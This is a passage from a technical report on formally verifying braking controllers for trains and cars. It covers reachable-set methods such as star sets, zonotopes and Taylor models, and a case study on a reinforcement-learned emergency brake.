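Mitsch and colleagues assumed a flat track and ignored curves and resistance. Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, included all of these. Their train obeys

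mv′ = F_L − F_B − F_G − F_C − F_R

The terms are:

- F_L, the pull of the locomotive.
- F_B = min(F₀ + ft, F_max), the braking force. It starts at F₀, grows at a rate f as the pressure change travels along the train, and levels off at F_max.
- F_G, the force from the slope, proportional to the train's weight and the average gradient beneath it. On a 3% descent, gravity cancels more than a fifth of the 1.33 m/s² calculated above.
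- F_C, the resistance from curves, proportional to weight and average curvature.
- F_R = Aw + Bn + Cwv + Dv², the Davis equation for rolling and air resistance. Here w is the weight and n the number of axles, and engineers determine the four coefficients by experiment.

Gradient and curvature depend on the track, which is unknown when the proof is made. Kabra and colleagues therefore represent them as arbitrary functions of position and assume only limits on their size and rate of change. Their first controller treats the whole track as the steepest permitted descent, which adds s to the train's acceleration. It ignores curves and resistance, which only help, and gives no credit for the air brakes. If the train may accelerate at up to A for a control cycle of T seconds, and can then brake at b without air brakes, it stops within

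vT + (A + s)T²/2 + (v + (A + s)T)²/(2(b − s))

This is the RSS distance for a stationary obstacle, with s added to the acceleration and subtracted from the braking.

They then tightened the estimate in three steps. The controller has the gradient at its present position, and railways limit how quickly a gradient may change, so the slope can get only a little steeper within one cycle. How much steeper depends on the distance covered, which depends on the speed, which depends on the slope. To avoid this circularity, the team first calculated the highest possible speed on the steepest slope. During braking, the estimate still assumes the steepest descent.

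Next, they counted the force of the air brakes as it builds up. Last, they included the Davis equation for train resistance. Its exact solution contains a tangent function, and no algorithm can decide every statement in arithmetic with such functions. They therefore held the resistance at its current value throughout each cycle. This is safe while the train can accelerate, because the real resistance then grows and the train ends up slower than estimated. Otherwise, the controller uses an estimate without resistance.

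The resulting theorem is that the train never passes the end of its permitted track, however many control cycles run. In a simulation of a loaded 75-car train travelling through a dip at 97 km/h, an existing braking algorithm stopped the train 616 m short of that point with a generous safety margin, and overshot it by 2.7 m without the margin. The verified controller stopped the train 101 m short, within the 305 m target. The controller also stopped the train safely on a 3% crest where the locomotive was too weak to hold it, but the proof does not cover that case because it violates the theorem's starting conditions.

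These controllers are symbolic rather than learned. People designed the formulas, and the proofs cover every action the formulas permit. The vehicle model omits wheel slip and brake fade. Its air brakes are ready for a full application as soon as the driver releases them, but real air brakes need time to recharge.

### Ranges, disturbances and free choices

The simplest way to handle an unknown quantity in a proof is to leave it as a symbol. Kabra and colleagues do this for the train's mass and brake force, so a railway can enter the values for each train without losing precision. This works only for quantities that someone can determine before the drive.

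If the braking deceleration b is not known exactly, the proof must cover a range of values, and the lowest one determines the stopping distance. If b may be anywhere from 6 to 8 m/s², the proof must allow 52 m for a stop from 25 m/s instead of 39 m, even if the brakes nearly always deliver 8 m/s².

A disturbance can change at every step. In the two-variable plant, one can add a term w to the speed update:

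v_next = v + u/15 + w

A disturbance w of up to 0.02 m/s in either direction allows an acceleration error of up to 0.3 m/s². If the error always has the same sign and the controller does not respond to it, the speed is off by 1.2 m/s after 60 steps and the distance by 2.4 m. The reachable set must include both extremes, so it widens with every step. Treating an unknown constant, such as the car's mass, as a disturbance is sound but overly conservative, because it adds trajectories on which the mass keeps changing.

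Nondeterministic choice lets the proof cover everything a component might do within stated limits, without assigning probabilities. Prebet and colleagues use it for the lead car, the timing of the controller and the strength of the brakes. A very rare combination therefore counts as much as a common one. By contrast, the FRA requires trains to stop in time with 99.9995% probability, according to Mitsch and colleagues. A proof gives a stronger guarantee while the train stays within the model's limits, but it doesn't estimate the risk if the train goes outside them.

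### Comparing the model with recordings

Someone must choose those limits, because the usual way of fitting a model does not provide them. Suppose three cars start a hard stop at 25 m/s and lose 8.5, 8.3 and 7.2 m/s in the first second. The best average fit is b = 8 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 39 m, but at 7.2 m/s² the third car needs 43 m. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that such a fit describes the system well on average but does not bound its deviations, and a safety proof needs that bound. A model conforms to a real system if it allows everything the system can do. A plant that allows any deceleration from 7.2 to 8.5 m/s² covers all three cars.

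Tran and colleagues checked their plant model by running it and the CARLA simulator from the same starting state. The trajectories matched closely, which is good evidence that the equations are about right. The match does not limit how far the two could differ on other runs, and because CARLA is itself a model, the comparison was not against a real car.

Lützow and colleagues distinguish three levels of conformance. Reachset conformance requires every measurement to lie in the model's reachable set for that time step. Trace conformance also requires a single run of the model to reproduce the whole sequence of measurements. Simulation conformance requires that run to match the system's internal states too, so those states must be recorded.

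The weakest level is enough to rule out collisions for a fixed sequence of commands. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this level for an autonomous vehicle, which is safe if the model's reachable set never includes any position that other traffic could occupy at the same time.

If a controller reacts to measurements, it is not enough for each measurement to lie in the model's reachable set. Suppose the model allows a distance sensor to read either 1 m too long or 1 m too short for a whole drive, while the real sensor switches between the two. Each reading lies in the reachable set, but no run of the model produces the sequence. The controller may then issue a series of commands that never occurs in the modelled closed loop, and take the car to a state that the proof does not cover. Trace conformance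 excludes this by requiring the model to reproduce every sequence that the real system can produce.

To make a model conform, Lützow and colleagues start with ordinary equations of motion and add unknown errors to the starting state, the inputs and the measurements. An optimisation then finds the smallest error ranges that let the model reproduce every recording. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, had already tried the reachset version on EDGAR, an automated research vehicle. They fitted the ranges to 84 short recordings and tested them on 304 others, where 98.9% of the measurements lay inside the reachable sets. Enlarging the ranges by a fifth raised this to 99.2%, and including every measurement required tripling the ranges.

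This test is much more demanding than comparing a few trajectories, but the fitted model is too coarse for the last metres of a stop. It allows position errors of up to 2.8 m in one direction, more than the 1.88 m that separated Tran and colleagues' car from the obstacle. It also takes the vehicle's acceleration as an input, so the result does not show how a brake command turns into deceleration.

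No finite set of recordings can prove conformance for every future drive. The 2026 method instead gives a statistical bound. With n recordings and d fitted error ranges, the average probability that a new drive conforms is at least

1 − d/(n + 1)

With five ranges and 500 recordings, this bound is 99%. Raising it to 99.9995%, the FRA's figure for trains, would take about a million recordings, although a drive that fails to conform does not necessarily end in a collision. Lützow and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor and on recordings of an industrial robot, not on a car.

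The bound also assumes that future drives come from the same distribution as the recordings. No number of stops recorded on a dry test track provides a bound for braking on ice.

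## How are all the states a braking car can reach computed?

A verifier computes the reachable set one control step at a time. It begins with a set of starting states, such as every combination of a distance from 39 to 41 m and a speed from 9 to 11 m/s, and then repeats a short loop:

1. Push the set of states through the network to get the set of commands the controller may issue.
2. Push the states and commands together through the plant to get the set of states at the next step.
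3. Test whether this new set overlaps the unsafe set.
4. If it does not, start again with the new set.

The loop ends at the horizon, or earlier if a set overlaps the unsafe set. An overlap proves a violation only if the sets are exact.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows by induction why the loop remains sound with over-approximations. The first set contains every starting state. If the set at one step contains every state the car can be in at that step, and neither push loses any, then the set at the next step does too.

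### A step by hand

The quality of the result depends on how the verifier describes the sets. Take a very small controller with a single ReLU unit, which commands a deceleration of

a = max(0, v − d/4)

It brakes whenever the car would reach the obstacle in less than four seconds at its present speed. It issues a command every half-second, and the plant is

d_next = d − v/2

v_next = v − a/2

Let d lie between 39 and 41 m and v between 9 and 11 m/s. The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, which stores only the smallest and largest values of each quantity. The value of d/4 lies between 9.75 and 10.25, so v − d/4 lies between −1.25 and 1.25, and the deceleration lies between 0 and 1.25 m/s². The lowest new speed is therefore 9 − 0.625 = 8.375 m/s, and the highest is 11 m/s.

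Neither extreme can occur. To reach 8.375 m/s, a car travelling at 9 m/s would have to brake at 1.25 m/s², but the controller doesn't brake at that speed. It commands 1.25 m/s² only at 11 m/s and 39 m. A car can't stay at 11 m/s, because the controller always brakes at 0.75 m/s² or more at that speed. The exact range of new speeds is 9 to 10.625 m/s.

The excess arises because the speed and the deceleration depend on the same state, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. The faster cars brake harder, which narrows the spread of speeds from 2 to 1.625 m/s, whereas interval arithmetic widens it to 2.625 m/s. The next step starts from this oversized box, so the error compounds. After one second, interval arithmetic gives speeds from 7.06 to 11 m/s, but the real ones lie between 8.81 and 9.75 m/s.

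*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that early verifiers had large over-approximation errors because they computed the range of the network's output with interval arithmetic and then passed it to a separate tool for the plant.

### Star sets

Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by describing states and commands with the same variables. They use star sets, which consist of a centre c, basis vectors g₁, …, gₘ and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁, …, αₘ. The star contains every point

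x = c + α₁g₁ + … + αₘgₘ

whose coefficients satisfy the constraints. The starting box above is a star with centre (40, 10), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients between −1 and 1. Each starting state has its own pair of coefficients, with d = 40 + α₁ and v = 10 + α₂.

A ReLU network requires only two operations on sets, and both are cheap for stars:

- **Affine maps.** The weighted sums in a layer have the form Wx + b. This map moves the centre to Wc + b, turns each basis vector gᵢ into Wgᵢ and leaves the constraints unchanged. The verifier only has to multiply matrices. Tran and colleagues note that the same map is the most expensive step when the sets are stored as ordinary polyhedra.
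- **Half-space cuts.** A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality. Because x depends linearly on the coefficients, cutting a star with a half-space adds one linear constraint on them. The centre and basis vectors stay the same.

To apply a ReLU unit, the verifier cuts the star in two where the unit's sum is zero. On the positive side, the unit passes its sum on unchanged. On the negative side, the verifier sets the unit's output to zero, which is another affine map. The verifier can skip the cut if the sum has the same sign everywhere in the star. It checks this by linear programming, a fast method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

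In the example, the unit's sum is v − d/4 = α₂ − α₁/4, and the cut produces two stars:

- Where α₂ ≥ α₁/4, the car brakes. Its new speed is 10 + α₁/8 + α₂/2, which ranges from 9.75 to 10.625 m/s.
- Where α₂ < α₁/4, the car coasts. Its new speed is 10 + α₂, which ranges from 9 to just under 10.25 m/s.

In both stars the new distance is 35 + α₁ − α₂/2. Together they give the exact range of speeds, 9 to 10.625 m/s.

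The shared coefficients also let a violation be traced back to its starting states. Suppose the speed after this step must not exceed 10.5 m/s. The braking star violates this limit where α₁/4 + α₂ > 1. The starting states that lead to a violation fill a triangle with corners at 40 m and 11 m/s, 41 m and 11 m/s, and 41 m and 10.75 m/s. This triangle is the complete counterexample region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists constructing such regions for neural networks as a feature of NNV, the tool that Tran and colleagues used.

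### Exact sets, or one box per step

The exact algorithm repeats this for every star at every step. For a plant of the form x_next = Ax + Bu, it works as follows:

1. Pass a star of states through the network. The result is one or more stars of commands, and the constraints on each one select exactly the states that lead to those commands.
2. For each command star, with centre c′ and basis vectors h₁, …, hₘ, form a star of next states with centre Ac + Bc′, basis vectors Agᵢ + Bhᵢ and the command star's constraints.
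3. Collect all these stars and repeat.

The shared coefficients are especially useful in Tran and colleagues' emergency-braking loop, where the network that converts brake commands into accelerations also takes the car's speed as an input. The verifier must track which commands go with which speeds. Polyhedra and intervals don't preserve these pairings, and in the team's tests they became too coarse to use after two steps.

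The drawback is that the number of stars can grow with every step. In the example, every car in the braking star is still braking at the second step, so that star stays whole. The coasting star splits in two, which makes three stars. A larger network can cause many more splits.

Tran and colleagues therefore offer a variant that needs less computation. After each step, it uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable over all the stars, then replaces the stars with the box these values define. The calculation within each step is still exact, but the box loses the relation between distance and speed. In the example, faster cars tend to end up closer to the obstacle, but the box also contains fast cars that are far away and slow cars that are close. The table compares the speeds in m/s.

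| Method | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic throughout | 8.375 to 11 | 7.06 to 11 |
| Stars, replaced by one box after each step | 9 to 10.625 | 8.69 to 9.88 |
| Exact stars | 9 to 10.625 | 8.81 to 9.75 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the link between state and command within each step. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) compromises between the two star algorithms by keeping several sets at each step and reducing their number only when it exceeds a chosen limit.

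The verifier can easily test a star against a linear unsafe set, such as d ≤ 0, by adding the inequality to the star's constraints and checking whether any coefficients satisfy them all. The time-to-collision requirement is nonlinear, so Tran and colleagues take the ranges of distance, speed and acceleration from the reachable set and find the largest possible 1/TTC. They compare this with 1/τ at the highest speed in the set, where the requirement is strictest. Using separate ranges again ignores how these variables depend on each other, but only in the test, so the error does not carry over to the next step.

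*NNV* (2020) offers both star algorithms for linear plants and networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which adds new kinds of star for video, graph networks and uncertain weights. This version also has a faster statistical mode for problems too large for a sound analysis, but that mode gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

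### Zonotopes and linear bounds

Other verifiers replace the ReLU's bend with something smoother, which avoids splitting the set but adds an error. They differ mainly in how much of the dependence between state and command they keep. For the same half-second step, they give these new speeds in m/s:

| Description of the set | New speed | Dependence on the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 8.375 to 11 | none |
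| Zonotope | 8.875 to 10.813 | linear, plus an independent error |
| Linear bounds | 8.875 to 10.625 | one linear bound on each side |
| Quadratic Taylor model | 8.975 to 10.756 | quadratic, plus an independent error |
| Star set | 9 to 10.625 | exact |

A zonotope is a star whose coefficients may each take any value from −1 to 1, with no other constraints. Affine maps are as cheap as for stars, but half-space cuts are not possible because the result is usually not a zonotope. A verifier can instead enclose the ReLU in a band between two parallel lines. In the example, the unit's sum s lies between −1.25 and 1.25, and over this range

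max(0, s) = s/2 + 0.3125 + 0.3125β

for some β between −1 and 1. The first term keeps the linear dependence on distance and speed. The new coefficient β covers the error, and the zonotope treats it as unrelated to the state although it isn't.

*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) refines zonotopes by allowing constraints on their coefficients, which makes exact reachable sets possible again for linear plants. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives the coefficients permanent labels, so that the same coefficients can be used for both the network and the plant. Its polynotopes also allow products of coefficients, so they can express polynomial dependence.

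Linear bound propagation finds one linear function of the starting state that lies below the quantity of interest and another that lies above it, rather than building a set at each layer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how this leading verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line and substitutes layer by layer until only the inputs remain.

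The lower bound on the new speed, v − max(0, s)/2, needs a line above the ReLU, because the ReLU is subtracted. The chord s/2 + 0.625 serves, and gives

v_next ≥ 0.75v + d/16 − 0.3125

which is at least 8.875 m/s. For the upper bound, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. A slope of 0 gives 11 m/s, no better than interval arithmetic, but a slope of 1 gives v/2 + d/8, which is at most the exact 10.625 m/s. The choice of line therefore matters.

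If the bounds are too loose, alpha-beta-CROWN splits the input box and computes new bounds for each part, an approach called branch and bound. One of its rules is to split the variable with the largest product of range and coefficient. In the lower bound above, this product is 2 × 0.75 for speed and 2 × 1/16 for distance, so it splits the speed range. Splitting at 10 m/s raises the lower bound from 8.875 to 8.958 m/s, which removes two-thirds of the error. Li and colleagues say that graphics processors can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

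Splitting also helps with cruder methods. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) divides the starting set into a uniform grid, computes reachable sets for each cell, and takes their union at each step. With interval arithmetic, the same split at 10 m/s raises the lower limit from 8.375 to 8.875 m/s but leaves the upper limit at 11 m/s.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that contains its error. Even after many steps, the polynomial's variables are still the starting distance and speed, so it approximates both the range of the present state and how that state depends on the starting state. Wang and colleagues call this a functional over-approximation.

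Verisig, an early tool of this kind, handles networks with smooth S-shaped units. According to Tran and colleagues, it converts such a network into an equivalent system that Flow*, an existing tool for differential equations, can analyse. Its successor, Verisig 2.0, also requires units with a derivative everywhere, which rules out ReLUs because they have a corner at zero.

*POLAR* (2021) handles the ReLU's corner with Bernstein polynomials, which require only that the function be continuous. POLAR-Express, a faster successor by Wang and colleagues, uses the fact that a ReLU never rises above its Bernstein polynomial p and that the gap between them is largest at zero. The ReLU therefore lies between p − p(0) and p. In the example, the first-order polynomial is the chord that linear bound propagation uses, with p(0) = 0.625. The second-order polynomial is 0.2(s + 1.25)², with p(0) = 0.3125,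 so the error band is half as wide.

A more accurate approximation of one unit does not always produce a more accurate result. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the more accurate of two cubic approximations of an S-shaped unit led to a remainder nearly twice as wide once they combined it with the uncertainty in the unit's input. Their tool therefore tries both Taylor and Bernstein polynomials and keeps whichever is better after this combination.

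Another source of error is the wrapping effect. If a square turns by 45°, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide. If that box turns by 45° and the verifier boxes it again, the new box is twice as wide as the original square, although the square has not grown. The same happens to the error intervals as they pass through a network's layers. POLAR and POLAR-Express reduce the effect by storing the intervals together with the linear maps applied to them and computing a box only at the end.

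A Taylor expansion is accurate near one point, but verification requires accuracy over a whole set. Xie and Alanwar describe why raising the polynomial's degree cannot always fix this. For an S-shaped unit 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)), an expansion around zero converges only for inputs within πτ of zero, which is about 3.1 when τ = 1 and 0.31 when τ = 0.1. This range is smallest for units that switch sharply, and outside it a higher degree makes the enclosure worse. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate the function over the whole interval. For the smooth function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, compared with 1.3 times for Chebyshev.

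Wang and colleagues compared seven methods on an adaptive cruise control problem with six state variables, 50 control steps and a smooth network with three layers of 20 units. POLAR-Express proved the requirement in about 3 seconds and Verisig 2.0 in 33 minutes. NNV, JuliaReach and a combination of alpha-beta-CROWN with Flow* returned "unknown". In that combination, alpha-beta-CROWN passed Flow* only ranges for the network's output, without the output's dependence on the car's state. The result is evidence against passing only ranges to the plant analysis, but it is little evidence about linear bounds computed through the whole loop.

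Two tools also proved the same property without functional over-approximation. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, took 3.7 seconds, and RINO, which uses intervals, took 10. But on a 12-variable quadrotor problem, CORA's computed sets failed to contain some simulated trajectories, so its implementation was unsound there. Because a sound method can be implemented incorrectly, comparing the computed sets with simulations is a useful check.

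### One action per cell

Kresse and colleagues use controllers that divide the state space into rectangular cells and issue one fixed action in each, so the command does not vary with the state inside a cell. When a box of states lies within one cell, the verifier can use the exact command instead of approximating a network. It applies the plant dynamics to the box, encloses the result in a new box, and splits the new box along the cell borders so that each piece has a single action. To limit the number of boxes, it may merge pieces that fall in the same cell.

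In the example, a cell with a fixed deceleration of 0.5 m/s² turns speeds of 9 to 11 m/s into 8.75 to 10.75 m/s, with no excess. But the new box still loses the relation between distance and speed, as in the boxed variant of the star method.

An ordinary ReLU network varies its command within each cell, so this method requires a different kind of controller. Kresse and colleagues train theirs by gradient descent, like an ordinary network, but it converts exactly into a circuit of lookup tables. A verifier can also use a grid with an existing network. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) computes all the possible actions in each cell and then marks every cell the system might enter. Treating all of these actions as possible everywhere in the cell again loses some of the dependence of the action on the state.

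Smaller cells reduce the error but require more computation. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) reports this trade-off in a standard two-variable problem, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. If a cell is too large, the over-approximation may include the cell among its own successors, and the verifier can't prove that the car ever leaves it. After repeated refinement, the grid had 341,523 cells.

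### Between two commands

So far the sets describe the car only at the moments when it receives a command. This is enough for an emergency stop, because a car that only moves forward is closest to the obstacle at the end of each step. But when one car follows another, the gap may be smallest partway through a step. A verifier for a continuous-time plant therefore also computes a flowpipe, a set that contains every state reachable between two commands.

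The controller holds its command constant during this time, so only the plant's equations matter. However, the rates of change depend on the states the verifier has to compute. A common solution is to guess a box of states, calculate the extreme rates of change within it and check that those rates cannot take the car out of the box during the step.

The car again starts in the box of 39 to 41 m and 9 to 11 m/s and decelerates at up to 1.25 m/s², but now it moves continuously. The verifier might guess that the speed stays between 8 and 11 m/s for half a second. In that time the speed can fall by at most 0.625 m/s and cannot rise, so the guess is correct, and the verifier can raise the lower limit to 8.375 m/s. At 11 m/s, the car covers at most 5.5 m, so the distance stays between 33.5 and 41 m throughout the step.

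A single box for the whole half-second is wide, but if the verifier divides the step into five, the first box covers only 37.9 to 41 m. Tran and colleagues also divide each control period of their nonlinear cruise-control plant into smaller steps. In each one, CORA replaces the plant's equations with linear equations and a bound on the error. All the resulting sets belong to the reachable set, but only the last one goes back to the network. POLAR-Express makes time a variable of the Taylor model, so one polynomial covers a whole small step.

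Some proofs cover only the discrete steps. Xie and Alanwar verify the formula that a simulator uses to advance the plant. They note that a proof about continuous motion would also need to enclose the simulator's error and the states within each step.

### Working backwards

Forward reachability computes the states the car can reach from a given set of starting states. Backward reachability starts with the unsafe set and finds the states that lead into it. The system is safe if none of those states is an intended starting state.

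*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where backward reachability works better than forward reachability. A robot approaches an obstacle and passes above or below it, depending on where it starts. A single convex forward set that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so the proof fails. The backward sets computed from the obstacle never touch the starting region, so the proof succeeds.

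Backward analysis is difficult because a network usually cannot be inverted. A ReLU outputs zero for every negative sum, and different inputs can produce the same weighted sum. In the small braking controller, every state with v ≤ d/4 produces the command zero, which leaves an unbounded set of possible distances and speeds. Tran and colleagues called backward analysis generally intractable for such systems. To find the highest safe starting speed, they instead ran the forward analysis repeatedly, raising the speed a little each time until the verdict became "uncertain".

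Rober and colleagues found a way to avoid inverting the network:

1. Find all states from which some permitted command would lead into the unsafe set, whatever the network does.
2. Bound the network's commands over this region with a forward tool.
3. Keep only the states from which a command within these bounds leads into the unsafe set.

Suppose the unsafe set for the small braking controller is d ≤ 0, and consider the states two steps earlier. A car that coasts for both steps covers v metres, so some permitted command leads to a collision from any distance up to v, which is 10 m at 10 m/s. But the controller brakes in all these states, and solving the update rules with its actual command shows that the car collides only if d ≤ 0.8v, which is 8 m at the same speed. A car that starts 8 m away at 10 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², is 3 m away at 6 m/s after one step, and reaches the obstacle after the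 next.

The example also shows why the analysis needs a limit on speed. However far away the car is, it hits the obstacle within two steps if it is going fast enough. Rober and colleagues therefore restrict the calculation to states that can occur in practice.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) tighten the backward sets iteratively. They bound the network over a large region, compute a backward set, and use this smaller set as the region for the next round. They also distinguish states that may reach a target under some disturbance from states that must reach it under every disturbance. To prove that a car avoids a collision, the verifier must over-approximate the states that may reach one, because leaving any out would make the proof unsound. It must under-approximate the states that are certain to reach a goal, such as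 stopping within 5 m of the obstacle, to prove that the car gets there.

Their method computes forward sets for most of the horizon and backward sets from the unsafe states for the remaining steps. The system is safe if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last forward set does not overlap any backward set. Backward steps take more computation, so the method runs at least three-quarters of the steps forward. For a simplified model of a steered car with a 50-step horizon, it ran 47 steps forward and three backward.

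## What was proved about a reinforcement-learning emergency brake controller?

Tran and colleagues trained an emergency brake controller and tabulated the speeds at which they proved it safe, which shows what these methods can do in practice. Later researchers reused the braking problem with controllers that are harder to verify.

### Training the brake

The team trained the controller with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for actions that can take any value in a range, such as the force on a brake. DDPG trains two networks. The actor is the controller itself, which maps distance and speed to a brake command. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that will follow if the car takes action a in state s. Training moves this estimate towards

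r + 0.99 Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is the actor's command there. It also adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Each update uses 32 steps drawn from a store of up to 100,000 past ones.

The actor is the small network with 50 and 30 hidden units. Its output is a ReLU capped at 1, which keeps the command between no braking and full braking. The critic is used only during training, so it does not need to be verified.

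During training the critic matters a great deal, because the car receives no reward or penalty until the approach is over. A collision costs 0.01 times the impulse of the impact. Stopping at a distance d of more than 5 m costs

20 + 1.6(d − 5)

The reward function deducts 28 points for a stop 10 m from the obstacle, about 20 for a stop at 5.1 m, and none for a stop at 4.9 m. If the impulse is in newton-seconds and the car weighs 1,500 kg, hitting the obstacle at 1 m/s loses about 15 points, so that collision scores better than stopping at 5.1 m. On these assumptions, even a controller that maximised the reward perfectly might not avoid every collision.

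In every training episode, the car started at 25 to 27.8 m/s and the obstacle came into view at roughly 100 m, the limit of the car's perception system. The controller was therefore trained on lower speeds and shorter distances only as the car slowed to a stop.

Together with the 80-unit network that converts brake commands into accelerations, the closed loop contains 160 hidden units.

### Sixty steps from one small box

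The main test starts from distances of 97 to 97.5 m and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. Polyhedra and intervals failed here after two steps, but star sets stayed accurate. The team timed both star algorithms, exact and boxed, on a four-core computer:

| Steps | Driving time | Exact stars | One box per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 s | 12 s | 10 s |
| 10 | 0.67 s | 32 s | 21 s |
| 20 | 1.33 s | 163 s | 43 s |
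| 30 | 2.00 s | 400 s | 64 s |
| 40 | 2.67 s | 532 s | 83 s |
| 50 | 3.33 s | 831 s | 104 s |

The exact algorithm slows down as the number of stars grows, while the boxed one takes about 2.1 s per step throughout. Its bounds are almost identical to the exact ones for the first 45 steps and slightly wider for the last five.

The time-to-collision requirement held at all 60 steps. So at any point in the first four seconds, every car that starts in the box of initial states can still avoid the obstacle by braking fully, provided it behaves like the plant model.

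A proof should cover at least the time a full stop takes. By the team's formula, a stop from 25 m/s takes 2 s, or 30 steps, and they doubled that to set a horizon of 60 steps.

### The highest verified speeds

A brake has to work at any distance, not just within one small box, so the team also divided the range from 10 to 100 m into nine bands. In each band they raised the starting speed until the verifier could no longer prove the requirement for 50 steps. The table compares their results with two limits calculated from the study's own formulas, all in m/s. Both limits apply to a car at the near end of the band, which is the hardest case.

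| Starting distance | Highest verified speed | Limit under full braking | Limit with no braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 4 | 15.8 | 2.8 |
| 20–30 m | 7 | 22.4 | 5.3 |
| 30–40 m | 8 | 27.4 | 7.6 |
| 40–50 m | 10 | 31.6 | 9.7 |
| 50–60 m | 15 | 35 (cap) | 11.7 |
| 60–70 m | 19 | 35 (cap) | 13.6 |
| 70–80 m | 21 | 35 (cap) | 15.3 |
| 80–90 m | 24 | 35 (cap) | 17.0 |
| 90–100 m | 26 | 35 (cap) | 18.7 |

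Under full braking, the car can stop within d metres from any speed up to √(25d) m/s. For 50 m, this limit is 35.4 m/s, just above the study's maximum speed of 35 m/s.

The last column is the highest speed at which a car that never brakes would pass the same 50-step test. Such a car covers 50v/15 metres in the 50 steps, and it passes if the remaining distance exceeds v²/12.5, the requirement for a coasting car. In the two bands from 30 to 50 m, the verified speeds are at most half a metre per second higher than this, so the proofs, though correct, are very weak evidence that the controller brakes. The proofs for longer distances are stronger evidence, because a car that starts 90 m away at 26 m/s can pass only if it slows down considerably within the 50 steps.

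The table also leaves out much of the range the controller was trained for. Training speeds went up to 27.8 m/s, and nearly two-thirds of that range is above the 26 m/s verified for the furthest band.

### The controller or the method?

The gap between the verified speeds and the full-braking limit could come from a controller that brakes too late or from a verifier that over-approximates too much. The table alone does not show which, because the algorithm returns only "safe" or "uncertain".

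There is good reason to blame the method for part of the gap. The simulated stop described at the start of the report began 97.3 m away and ended 8.53 s later, 1.88 m from the obstacle. A car that kept to the verified speed in every band would need 8.55 s just to reach the 10 m mark. At some point, then, the simulated car was going faster than the verified limit for its distance, and it still stopped in time. (It may have failed the time-to-collision test on the way, which is stricter than avoiding a crash.)

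The width of the bands is a likely source of error. Each band is 10 m wide, twenty times as wide as the box on which the team measured its method's accuracy, so the near-zero errors measured there may not hold for the bands. A wide band also covers more of the network's linear regions and increases the error from the boxed algorithm's separate treatment of distance and speed. Narrower bands would probably have raised some of the limits, but they would have required more runs.

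At long range, the controller's gentle braking may account for more of the gap. Stopping from 26 m/s within 90 m takes a constant deceleration of 3.8 m/s², not far above the average of 3 m/s² in the simulated stop. The reward penalised stopping early and did not favour braking harder than necessary. A controller trained this way would be unlikely to match the full-braking limit, which is based on a deceleration of 12.5 m/s² from the first instant.

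This explanation works less well at short range. A car at 4 m/s needs only 0.8 m/s² to stop within 10 m, and a controller that could not also stop from 5 m/s in that distance would be a poor one. The controller may be that poor, since training never started so close, but over-approximation seems at least as likely. Simulating drives from the first speeds at which each proof failed, as the team did for its cruise controllers, would help to identify the cause. A collision would show that the controller was at fault, while a long series of safe stops would suggest that the verification method was.

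### The rest of the stop

The 60-step proof covers less than half of a stop like the simulated one, which took 128 steps. (Strictly, it does not cover that run at all, because the car started at 25.55 m/s and the box ends at 25.5.) At the run's average deceleration, a car would still be travelling at about 13.5 m/s after 60 steps, or four seconds. The simulated car was probably somewhat slower by then, because it must have braked harder early on to cover less distance than it would have under steady braking. But it was still moving, and the proof does not cover what the network does after that.

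Accuracy is a more serious barrier to a longer horizon than computing time. At 2.1 s per step, the boxed algorithm would get through 128 steps in about four and a half minutes, so computing time does not explain the short horizon. The car, however, ends up with only 1.88 m to spare before the obstacle. If the controller did nothing to even out the starting speeds, their spread of 0.3 m/s would grow to 2.6 m of distance over 8.5 s. The proof could succeed only if the controller corrected most of that spread and the reachable sets were tight enough to show it. The plant's update rules also contain nothing to hold a stopped car at zero speed, so the conversion network would have to return an acceleration of exactly zero at that point, or the model car would creep forward or reverse.

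The assumed full-braking deceleration of 12.5 m/s² is too high for ordinary tyres, but the time-to-collision test partly compensates by requiring more distance when the car is braking more gently. When the car is braking at less than about 5.5 m/s², the test requires more than v²/16 metres, the distance needed for a real full stop at 8 m/s². This car usually brakes more gently than that, so passing the test usually leaves enough room for an emergency stop on a dry road. On a road where the tyres can deliver less than 6.25 m/s², passing the test does not guarantee enough room, however gently the car is braking.

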